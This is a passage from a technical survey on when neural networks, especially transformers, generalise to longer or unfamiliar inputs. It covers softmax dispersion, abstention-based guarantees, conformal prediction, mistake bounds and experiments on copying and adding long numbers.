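For transformers, the more important limit is the number of tokens. An attention head gives each token k a score eₖ, known as its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1:

αₖ = exp(eₖ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

Suppose all logits lie between m and M, and let δ = M − m. The numerator is at most exp(M), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m). Therefore

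αₖ ≤ exp(δ)/n.

If δ stays fixed, every weight tends to zero as the string grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls this dispersion. For example, if one of n tokens has a logit higher than all the others by a fixed gap g, and the others have equal logits, its weight is exp(g)/(exp(g) + n − 1).

| Gap | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
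|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 18% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% | 77% |

A head that looks perfectly focused at 1,000 tokens can thus lose its focus at a million with no change in its weights.

Veličković and colleagues prove that δ is bounded throughout a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The input vectors come from a finite set, so they lie in a bounded region. A continuous feed-forward layer maps a closed, bounded region to another one, and attention outputs are weighted averages, so they stay within the region spanned by the values they average. By induction, the queries and keys in every layer have bounds that do not depend on the length of the string, and so do the logits, which are products of queries and keys. The proof does not cover heads that see only a fixed number of recent tokens, or heads that subtract from each token's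 logit a penalty that grows without limit with the token's distance.

The theorem holds for any weights, so better training cannot avoid dispersion. But it does not establish how long an input must be before dispersion matters. When Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across attention heads and reached 14.78. At the average spread, no token among 4,000 can have more than about 7% of the attention weight. At the largest spread, a single token could keep half the weight in a string of 2.6 million tokens. The largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.74, which raises that length to about 165 trillion tokens. Dispersion is no practical obstacle for such a head if its spread stays that large.

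Dispersion also does no harm to tasks that need an average, such as majority, and it need not harm tasks where the number of relevant tokens grows with the string, since those tokens can share the weight. It is a problem for tasks that depend on a fixed number of tokens, such as finding the largest item in a list. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to do this with lists of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

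### Attempts to keep attention sharp

Dividing all logits by a number below 1, called the temperature, widens the gaps between them. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the token with the largest logit. This helps only if that token is the right one, which becomes less likely as the number of tokens grows. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature by an amount that depends on how spread out the weights already are. On the list task, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but recover little of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the same change improved results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They call the method ad hoc and acknowledge that the theorem still applies to it.

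Other researchers multiply the logits by log n. A gap of g then becomes g log n, and the top token's weight is n^g/(n^g + n − 1). As n grows, this weight tends to 1 if g is above 1 and to 0 if g is below 1, so the scaling prevents dispersion in heads with a gap above 1. With g = 2, for example, the weight is 99.9% at 1,000 tokens. But the scaling applies equally to every head, so it also sharpens heads that should average over many tokens, and it gives a wrong token more weight when a head scores that token highest.

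Replacing softmax is another option. Linear and sigmoid attention do not require the weights to add up to 1, so extra tokens do not dilute them, but Veličković and colleagues note that ranking items becomes much harder. Hard attention, which picks out single tokens, is difficult to train at scale. Local attention limits the number of competing tokens, but it prevents the model from attending directly to distant ones.

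Softmax can also fail in the opposite way. *SSA* (2025) describes attention heads that put nearly all their weight on one token, relevant or not, when an input number is larger than any in training. Lowering the temperature would make this failure worse.

### A preference for functions of low degree

More specifically, for functions of bits, Abbe and colleagues found that training favours the lowest-degree functions among those that fit the data, as mentioned earlier. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, every function of n bits is a sum of products of distinct bits, each with a coefficient, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Parity is the product of all n bits, so it has degree n, the highest possible.

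The infinite-width formula suggests one reason. Its solution is the function with the smallest total penalty among those that fit the data. Each product of inputs adds a penalty equal to its squared coefficient divided by the weight that the kernel gives to products of that degree. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₂ is +1 in every training example. Then any mixture px₁ + qx₁x₂ with p + q = 1 fits the data, including x₁ alone. If the kernel gives degree one ten times the weight of degree two, the mixture with the smallest penalty has p = 10/11 and q = 1/11. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, its output is 9/11, or about 0.82, while the correct answer is −1.

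Longer strings create the same situation for parity. If a network has 20 input positions, with +1 as padding, and the training strings fill only the first ten, then the product of all 20 bits equals the product of the first ten on every training string. The product of the first ten is the function of lower degree. It ignores the last ten positions, so it gives the correct parity exactly half the time on random strings that fill all 20.

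The bias can also cause worse errors than ignoring new information. Suppose the training strings fill all the positions but contain at most two −1s. Let s be the number of −1s. The correct answers are 1, −1 and 1 for s = 0, 1 and 2, and the lowest-degree function that fits them is 1 − 4s + 2s². For s = 3, this function gives 7, but the correct answer is −1. In general, if training covers strings with at most k −1s, the lowest-degree function has the wrong sign on every string with exactly k + 1 of them.

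If the model writes the running parity after each bit, as described earlier, each new answer has degree two, however long the input is. The preference for low degree then favours the target.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, because the degree of a function depends on how one encodes tokens as bits, and ordinary text has no natural bit encoding.

### Recurrent networks and unfamiliar states

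A recurrent network updates its state with the same learned rule at every step, so extrapolating to longer strings means applying that rule more times. Cohen-Karlik and others have studied when gradient descent finds a linear recurrence that extrapolates this way. The starting weights can affect whether it finds one.

Take a linear network whose state has many numbers. At each step, the i-th number is multiplied by aᵢ and receives bᵢ times the new token, and the output adds up the state with weights cᵢ. A token j steps back then has a total weight of

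b₁c₁a₁ʲ + b₂c₂a₂ʲ + …

If the target is the earlier recurrence with weights 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on, training on strings of three tokens determines only the first three weights. A network with a large state can match these and still have the wrong later weights. For example, if the aᵢ are 0, 1 and −1 and the products bᵢcᵢ are 3/2, 3/4 and −1/4, the weights are 2, 1, ½, 1, ½, 1, …, so the influence of old tokens never fades.

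Now suppose that training starts with bᵢ = cᵢ for every i. The gradients of bᵢ and cᵢ are then equal, so the two stay equal throughout training, and every product bᵢcᵢ is a square and cannot be negative. If training reaches zero error, the first three weights give

Σ bᵢcᵢ(aᵢ − ½)² = ½ − 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so each must be zero, and aᵢ is ½ wherever bᵢcᵢ is positive. The network is therefore correct at every length, however many numbers its state has. The starting weights and gradient descent rule out the bad solution, which the data and the architecture both allow.

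Like the earlier theorem about state-space models, this conclusion requires exactly zero error. The example also has a fixed, linear update, whereas current state-space models, such as Mamba2, stack many layers and let the input control how fast the state decays.

According to Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), Buitrago and Gu (2025) attributed these larger models' failures on long strings to a mismatch between the recurrent states that occur in training and those that occur in use. For example, suppose a state is a single number that starts at 0 and, with each token, is multiplied by 0.99 and then increased by 1. It reaches 63 after 100 tokens and approaches 100 on longer strings. If all training strings have at most 100 tokens, later layers never encounter values between 64 and 100 during training, so nothing in training fixes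 their response to them. With a factor of 0.9 instead, the number is within 0.001 of its limit of 10 after 100 tokens, so longer strings produce practically no new values.

Extrapolating to longer sequences is therefore like other extrapolation, except that the network's state, rather than its input, falls outside the range seen in training. One possible remedy is to expose the network to a wider range of states during training. But even covering every state would guarantee correct outputs only if the network also learned the correct response to each one.

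### Transformers that learn to reason step by step

A few theorems show that gradient descent can lead a transformer to a solution that works on problems longer than those it was trained on. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, for a task that requires tracking a changing state. The state could be, for example, the position of a dial numbered 0 to 5. The prompt says that x₁ is x₀ turned by two places, that x₂ is x₁ turned by five places, and so on, and then gives the position of x₀. If x₀ is 3, the model should write that x₁ is 5, then that x₂ is 4, and continue to the end. Writing intermediate answers like this is called chain-of-thought.

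Each step requires two things. Attention must find the latest answer and the instruction that mentions the same variable, and the feed-forward part must then apply the turn. The proof makes several assumptions about how the model learns to do this:

- The transformer has one layer and no information about positions.
- Each instruction and each answer is a single unit with five slots, and the vectors for different tokens are at right angles to one another.
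- Training can change only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix, both of which compare variable names.
- The feed-forward part learns first, on one-step problems, while attention stays uniform. Attention then learns on two-step problems while the feed-forward part stays fixed.
- The gradients are exact averages over the training distribution, so there is no sampling error.

As the vocabulary size d tends to infinity, the trained model solves problems with up to about d^c steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1. The theorem does not give the value of c. If c were ½, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would allow problems on the order of 100 steps. Accuracy here means the average per step when all earlier answers are correct. The chance of a mistake anywhere in a problem is at most the number of steps times the average error per step, so with an average error of 0.01%, the chance of failure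 over 160 steps is at most 1.6%.

The limit on length comes from dispersion. Training raises the logit gap for the relevant instruction to a multiple of log d, which leaves only about 1/d^c of the attention for irrelevant ones. Adding more instructions increases that share until attention no longer concentrates on the relevant one. The result agrees with the theorem of Veličković and colleagues because it guarantees a long but limited range.

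Huang, Wen and colleagues also study a harder task, in which each instruction rearranges n objects arbitrarily and the model tracks one of them. When n is 5 or more, researchers believe that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this task for long inputs without intermediate steps. For this task, the theorem guarantees generalisation only to twice the training length. To go further, the model labels problems of twice the length with its own answers, trains on them, and repeats. About ten rounds are enough to reach 1,000 steps. The labels are reliable because each round starts with a model that already solves problems of the new length. The theorem does not rule out generalisation beyond a factor of two without self-training.

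Their explanation for the difference is that many rearrangements move an object to the same place, so attention to the wrong instruction often gives the right answer and training does not correct it. With five objects, 24 of the 120 rearrangements, or one in five, move a given object to the same place. But on the six-position dial, a randomly chosen instruction also has the right turn one time in six, so this cannot fully explain the gap in their experiments. Another reason, according to the analysis, is that the network learns unequal weights for actions and values in the harder task, which makes it difficult to balance attention between the two.

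The experiments used a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, trained on five-step problems. On the dial task, it stayed almost perfect up to 160 steps, even when it had to rely on its own earlier answers. On the five-object task, it did not generalise nearly as far, but after self-training on 10, 20 and 40 steps it was also almost perfect at 160.

These results are about a real training algorithm, but the setting is far from a production model, which has many layers, trains all its weights together on samples of text, and has to learn where one instruction ends and the next begins. The absence of positions also matters to the result. The model finds instructions by variable name, and the short problems draw on all the names, so longer problems contain more names at once but no new ones.

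Related proofs make similar simplifications. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that gradient descent can find a step-by-step procedure for predicting from the most similar examples in the prompt. In the proof, the training signal covers only the first step, and one attention matrix stays fixed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses training in stages that teach the model to do without written steps. Each stage trains one more layer with a single gradient step.

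### Training for longer can make extrapolation worse

The infinite-width theorems assume that training continues until it converges, but in practice a network may extrapolate best before then. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a transformer with 400 million parameters on text of up to about 2,000 tokens and tested it on retrieval tasks two to four times as long. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights at every step, performance on the longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its peak. They report that Buitrago and Gu had found the same effect of long training in linear recurrent networks.

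They attribute this to models overfitting to the training length. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, reduced the problem in both transformers and Mamba2. Dropout usually comes before normalisation, and Vasylenko and colleagues prove that this order makes the average signal smaller during training than in use. If the affected values account for all of the signal and dropout removes 10% of them, the average falls by about 5%. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this shift.

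A version of SmolLM3, an open language model with three billion parameters, used this change and limited attention to 4,000 tokens in some layers. It retrieved a hidden item perfectly from texts 64 times as long as those in its training. This model is much closer to production systems than the models in the theorems, but it has no comparable guarantee. The paper's proofs cover the mean and variance of values inside the network, not its error on longer texts.

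## What can be promised if the model may abstain or be checked?

The impossibility theorems assume the learner must answer every input. If it may decline some, a guarantee can hold for test inputs of any kind. A learner that declines everything makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often it declines ordinary inputs.

### Rejecting individual inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for a learner that may abstain. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary test distribution Q. The true function belongs to the class H and is the same for both distributions. The learner returns a function h and a set of inputs on which it will use h, and rejects all other inputs. PQ learning, as they call this, requires both a small probability that the learner accepts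 an input from Q and gets it wrong, and a small probability that it rejects an input from P.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps.

1. Choose a function h in H that fits the training labels, and accept every input for now.
2. Look for another function c in H that also fits the training labels but disagrees with h on accepted inputs that make up more than a fraction ε of the test sample.
3. If there is such a c, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

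The true function also fits the training labels, so when the algorithm stops, h disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the test sample, not counting rejected inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, because h and c agree on all of them, and by a sampling argument it also accepts most new inputs from P.

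With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate under P is at most ε\* and the error rate under Q is at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs on which functions in H can produce every possible labelling. With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the limits are 3.4% for rejections and 6.8% for errors. For a network with a million 64-bit weights, all we know without further analysis is that d is at most 64 million. If d is 64 million, ε\* stays above 1 until n reaches about 12 billion.

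Rejectron can avoid errors by abstaining on every test string, as the example with strings of a's and b's shows. Suppose again that the training strings have an even number of b's and the test strings an odd number. Then h₁ (even number of a's) and h₂ (even length) agree on every training string and disagree on every test string. If one of them is true, Rejectron chooses one, finds the other and rejects the whole test set. If H contained only h₁ and h₃ (begins with a), the training data would soon rule out the wrong one, and Rejectron would answer every test string correctly.

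The rejection rate under Q is at most the rejection rate under P plus the total variation distance TV(P, Q). If P and Q have disjoint supports, this distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The guarantee is better for inputs that are not much more likely under Q than under P. If the rejection rate under P is 1%, an input drawn from Q has at most a 10% chance of being both rejected and at most ten times as likely under Q as under P.

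The learner needs to see the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose H contains every classifier that assigns label 1 inside some interval on the real line and 0 outside it, and all the training labels are 0. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Without seeing the test inputs, a learner would have to reject every gap, because all the test inputs might fall inside the interval. A learner that sees them can reject only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answer 0 everywhere else. It then makes at most k errors, since the interval lies within one gap.

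For a language model, the developer would have to collect a batch of prompts before deciding which to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a system could answer immediately and review its answers later, for example once a day. Their experiments use images of handwritten letters, not text. They also show that the guarantee weakens without realizability. If the best function in H has an error rate of η under both distributions, there can be cases where the combined rate of errors and rejections is unavoidably on the order of √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%.

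### Stopping partway through a sequence

A model that generates text makes a long series of predictions, and one bad token can affect all those after it. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend Rejectron to such series of decisions. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, such as driving with recorded steering commands. In the test environment it sees only the situations, such as dashcam footage from a new city.

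The learner picks a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that matches all the training demonstrations. It also picks a few other matching policies as validators. It follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

A few validators are enough because policies drawn at random from the same distribution are interchangeable. If we draw 20 matching policies this way, each is equally likely to be the first to depart from the policy in use, so that chance is at most 5% on any route. If 19 of them serve as validators, they miss the twentieth policy's departure at most 5% of the time. An argument from game theory then shows that validators can be chosen at random in a way that guarantees the same 5% limit for every matching policy, including the expert's.

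If the learner instead applied PQ learning separately at each step, the number of training sequences in the bound would grow with the square of the number of steps, which is a factor of a million for 1,000 steps. The validator method avoids this factor if the same policy is used at every step and the total cost of a sequence has a fixed limit.

The method does not transfer directly to text generation. If each situation is the text so far, an expert's series of situations already contains each next token, so the supposedly unlabelled test data would be examples of correct output.

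### Testing the whole dataset first

A learner could instead decide once whether to trust its function on the test data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require that if such a learner accepts the test data, its error rate on the test distribution is at most ε. They also require it to accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Each requirement must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The error bound applies to any test distribution, but the efficient algorithms need a training distribution of a known kind, such as the uniform distribution over binary strings of one length.

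Their general method compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 binary tokens, and both the true function and the learner's function are decision trees that read at most two tokens of any string. The disagreement between two such trees is a polynomial of degree at most four in the tokens, so the error rate depends only on averages of products of up to four tokens. If these averages are the same in the training and test data, the error rate is too.

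This can give a guarantee even when the training and test supports are disjoint. Suppose the training strings are uniform over all 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s, and the test strings are uniform over those with an odd number. Any 99 positions look like independent coin tosses in both sets, so all averages of up to four tokens match. The learner can therefore accept, although the total variation bound is vacuous. The guarantee requires the target to be a small tree. If the target could be parity, the averages would still match, but the error rate on the test strings might differ from the rate on the training strings.

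This example requires comparing about 4.1 million averages, and the number grows quickly with the degree. For some classes, no faster method exists. One is the class of monotone functions on binary strings, where changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Under the uniform distribution, ordinary learning takes time of roughly 2^√d for strings of length d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that learning with this test takes time exponential in d. The learner may also reject the entire test set because of a harmless shift, since it only has to accept when the two distributions are equal.

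Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting whole datasets is no easier than choosing which inputs to reject if the training distribution can be anything. When a tester rejects a dataset, it has distinguished training samples from test samples. Their algorithm turns this into a rule that does slightly better than chance at telling which distribution a single input comes from. It combines many such rules to divide the inputs into three kinds of region: those where the tester accepts, those that contain almost only test inputs, and those that contain almost only training inputs. The learner rejects inputs in the second kind. It can give any label to inputs in the third kind, because so few test inputs fall there.

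Testing is therefore computationally hard even for halfspaces, which check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. An efficient algorithm would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses.

Most of these results concern much simpler classes than transformers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks with real-valued outputs, if extreme inputs are rare enough in training. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a PQ learner by fitting a polynomial to the training labels and filtering the inputs.

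### When can a learner detect unfamiliar inputs?

Both approaches use a sample of test inputs. Detection is harder when the detector learns only from ordinary training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that must label ordinary inputs correctly and flag foreign ones, whose true labels are not among the training labels. They call detection learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest possible error for its class of detectors as the training sample grows. This must hold for every allowed pair of ordinary and foreign distributions and every mixture of the two.

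If ordinary and foreign inputs can overlap, a detector cannot always learn from the training data which inputs to flag. Suppose one string makes up 10% of ordinary inputs and 50% of foreign ones. If 1% of the traffic is foreign, ordinary occurrences of the string make up 9.9% of all inputs and foreign occurrences make up 0.5%, so the detector should accept it. If half the traffic is foreign, the figures are 5% and 25%, so the detector should flag it. The training data are the same in both situations.

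Detection can remain impossible even when ordinary and foreign inputs do not overlap. For detector classes based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough training sample contains practically all the ordinary ones, so a detector can flag anything absent from it. In an infinite set, new ordinary inputs may keep appearing, and the detector has no general way to distinguish them from foreign ones.

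There are finitely many strings up to any fixed length, but this helps little with language. Almost no long passages of ordinary text appear in the training data, so this detector would flag nearly all of them.

Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible and they satisfy a compatibility condition with the hypothesis class. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the necessary sample size vary from case to case. The difference between the two requirements resembles that between goals A2 and A1, and the weaker one has the same drawback, since the user may not know when the data are sufficient.

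Length is an exception, since a program can detect a string longer than the training limit by counting its tokens. But such a detector shows only that the input is out of support, and the model's answer may still be correct.

### Conformal prediction and the ratio of probabilities

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outputs that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Suppose there are 999 examples, each with a score that measures how badly the model's prediction fits the correct output. The prediction set for a new input contains every output whose score is at most the 900th smallest calibration score. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the score of its correct output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the set contains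 that output with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model gives large sets.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and others, extends the method to a known change in the input distribution. Each calibration example gets the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), where P is the calibration distribution and Q is the test distribution, so inputs that are more common in the test than in calibration count for more. The new input also gets a weight, which the method places at an infinite score because the true score is unknown, as *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes. The limit is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

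If the calibration weights add up to 999 and w(x) is above 111, the new input has more than 10% of the total weight, so the limit is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible output. For an input outside the support of P, P(x) is zero and w(x) is infinite, so this happens however large the calibration set is. The theorem therefore assumes that Q gives no probability to inputs that P cannot produce, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states. If a model is calibrated on strings of up to 8,000 tokens, this method gives no useful prediction set for longer strings.

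*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage for every shift in a class, without needing to know in advance which one will occur. These shifts only reweight the original distribution, so they cannot add inputs outside its support.

The same limit matters for language models that use conformal prediction to decide when to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites one such method, by Abbasi-Yadkori and others (2024). The standard guarantee applies if the calibration questions and the users' questions come from the same distribution. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a ratio of likelihoods to decide which predictions to accept. It reports better results than other methods on image and language tasks when the input distribution changes, but benchmark results do not guarantee a bound on the error for arbitrary inputs.

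### Limiting the number of mistakes

If the learner receives the correct label after each prediction, we can limit its total number of mistakes instead of asking when it has found the target. Littlestone studied this setting in 1988. An opponent names an input, waits for the learner's prediction and then declares it wrong, which is allowed as long as some function in H still fits all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force however the learner predicts.

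Formally, the Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that meets two conditions. Each branching point has an input and two branches, labelled 0 and 1. For every path from top to bottom, some function in H assigns each input on the path the label of the branch taken. Littlestone proved that this depth equals the best possible limit on mistakes.

In the earlier example of singleton indicators, now without the zero function, each hᵢ labels only input i with 1. A learner that predicts 0 until a 1 appears makes only that one mistake, because the 1 identifies the target. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, since a label of 1 leaves only one function and no further branching is possible. But as Yang, Li and colleagues point out, no fixed number of examples is enough to identify every target, because any number of 0s can come before the 1.

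This limit, unlike a training length, holds for any order in which the inputs arrive. For the class of h₁, h₂ and h₃, no number of training strings is enough for every order, but a learner that predicts by majority vote among the functions that still fit makes at most one mistake, because a wrong majority rules out at least two of the three. For any finite class, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining functions, so a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions allows at most 1,000 mistakes.

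For infinite classes, there may be no limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose the target accepts strings of at least k tokens for some unknown k. If k is between 1 and 2²⁰, the opponent can force 20 mistakes by repeatedly choosing a string whose length is in the middle of the remaining range. If k can be any number, the opponent can force as many mistakes as it likes.

The main drawback of this guarantee is that it requires feedback, which a deployed language model often does not get. Users also get no warning before a mistake. With singleton indicators, the one mistake may come at the first input or the billionth, and that input may be the only one that matters to the user.

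### Proving properties of a trained network

All these guarantees concern learning. After training, one can also try to prove that a particular network is correct on a stated set of inputs. Such a proof requires a definition of the correct output, which exists for sorting a list but usually not for continuing a story.

For strings of bounded length, we can in principle run the network on every input. This is feasible for a network that finds the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64, which has about 17 million possible inputs, but not for one that takes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and others use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation than running every input would take.

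For example, suppose two tables describe a simplified network that has one attention head, ignores positions and finds the largest number in a list. In the first table, the attention logit of a larger number is always at least 2.5 above that of a smaller one. The second gives the score that each attended number contributes to each possible answer, which is 10 for the number itself and between −1 and 1 for any other. In a list of four numbers, the largest gets at least 80% of the attention. Its score is then at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, while any other answer scores at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Checking about 8,000 table entries therefore proves that the network always answers correctly, without running it on all 17 million possible lists.

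The same calculation works whenever the largest number gets more than 55% of the attention, which a gap of 2.5 guarantees for lists of up to ten numbers. If training used only lists of four numbers, this proves the network correct on about 10¹⁸ lists, including lists outside the training support. The proof cannot extend to all lengths. If the gap between 64 and 63 is exactly 2.5, then in a list with one 64 and 9,999 copies of 63, the 64 gets only about 0.1% of the attention, and the network outputs 63.

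*Compact Proofs* studies real one-layer transformers that have only attention and find the largest of several numbers. Parts of their weights have no known explanation, so a proof must assume the worst about each part. These worst cases add up and loosen the bound, which the paper identifies as a key obstacle. It leaves feed-forward layers, layer normalisation and more complex tasks to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on the method by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025), and notes that bounds are usually vacuous without an explanation of the network's mechanism.

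A basic question about a network that outputs yes or no is whether it outputs yes for at least one string, when strings can be of any length. A network that looks for forbidden strings, for example, is useless if it never outputs yes. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report how hard this question is to answer for several types of transformer, combining their own results with earlier ones.

| Type of transformer | Does it accept any string? |
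|---|---|
| Fixed precision, including inside attention | An algorithm can decide, since any accepted string implies one of at most exponential length |
| Attention that selects a single position | An algorithm can decide, but may need memory exponential in the size of the network |
| Fixed precision, but no rounding inside attention | No algorithm can decide in general |
| Uniform attention | No algorithm can decide in general |

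The third row follows from the undecidability of C-RASP. "In general" means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every network of that type. A proof may still exist for a particular network, and if the network accepts a string, trying all strings in order of length will eventually find one. But finding nothing after a million tokens does not by itself show that the network accepts no strings.

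## How well do the guarantees match what models do in experiments?

Experiments measure how often a trained model is right on a sample of longer or less familiar inputs. Some models succeed on tasks where no theorem guarantees success, and others fail even though their model class contains a correct function.

### Copying long strings

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, trained several architectures to copy random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole copy was right. All the models learned to copy perfectly at the training lengths. The accuracy of an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and of Mamba (a state-space model) fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded those lengths, while that of the transformers fell more gradually.

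The transformers' results depended on the positional encoding, which is how attention accounts for token positions. RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. It did much worse on long strings than ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention logit, and worse than no positional encoding. The best method was Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend to only a few recent tokens and others attend to the whole string. It was almost perfect on strings of 1,000 letters, 20 times the length of the longest training string. The guarantee based on C-RASP programs does not cover copying arbitrary strings.

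Mamba's failure is also hard to explain from theory. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy strings that contain more information than the state can hold. If the state can take S different values and there are D letters, the error rate on random strings of length L is above 1 − S/Dᴸ. But a random letter carries only 4.7 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 6,800 letters. A lack of memory is therefore unlikely to explain failure just above 50 letters. More likely, training produced a rule that works only up to the training length.

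The transformer with Hard-ALiBi seems to copy by lookup. It takes the last few letters it has written, finds the same run of letters in the input, and writes the letter that comes next there. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated runs in the input. Repeats of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy started to fall when the repeated run had five or more. We would expect this if the model looks up about five letters at a time, because a repeat that long gives it two matches and it cannot tell which one to continue from.

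### Adding long numbers

Nogueira and others found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, according to Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues. Models did generalise from 30 digits to 60, but beyond a certain point more training data made little difference. This fits the theory, because more examples of the same lengths cannot rule out a function that differs from addition only on longer numbers.

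Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. This required writing the digits of each number in reverse order, so that the model could work from the last digit to the first as people do on paper, and marking each digit's place with a symbol called an index hint. In ordinary digit order, the hints change 42 + 39 = 81 to a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Without the hints, none of the positional encodings they tried generalised to longer sums.

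The ten runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples also had a large effect on that accuracy, even with the same starting weights. The training data evidently did not determine how the model would add longer numbers.

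The scoring exaggerates these differences somewhat, because a sum counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. A model that gets each digit right independently 99.9% of the time gets 90% of 100-digit sums right, while one with 99% accuracy per digit gets only 37% right. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the errors were single wrong digits, so some of the weaker runs may have learned nearly the right procedure.

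*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar variation in models trained mainly on addition with reversed digits. Training examples had up to 16 digits for this main task and up to 32 for easier related tasks, such as adding without carrying. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy on the main task varied considerably across five random seeds, although the data were identical. Above 32 digits, where no task had training examples, accuracy stayed low.

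Small models without such help still fail on very simple rules. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), transformers trained on mixtures of arithmetic tasks scored zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with seven to ten digits. They also scored zero on finding the next whole number, although most did well on this task at the training lengths. The scores are averages over three seeds and were zero for every mixture that included the task. A transformer can certainly represent the rule for adding 1 to a ten-digit number, so the failure comes from which rule training selects. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) likewise notes that standard transformers struggle to generalise to longer binary sums without index hints.

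### Tests of the C-RASP prediction

Huang and colleagues' experiments on 17 formal languages supported the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer strings when a C-RASP program exists for the task. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture on 125 regular languages (those that finite automata can recognise). They first proved that an algorithm can decide whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program.

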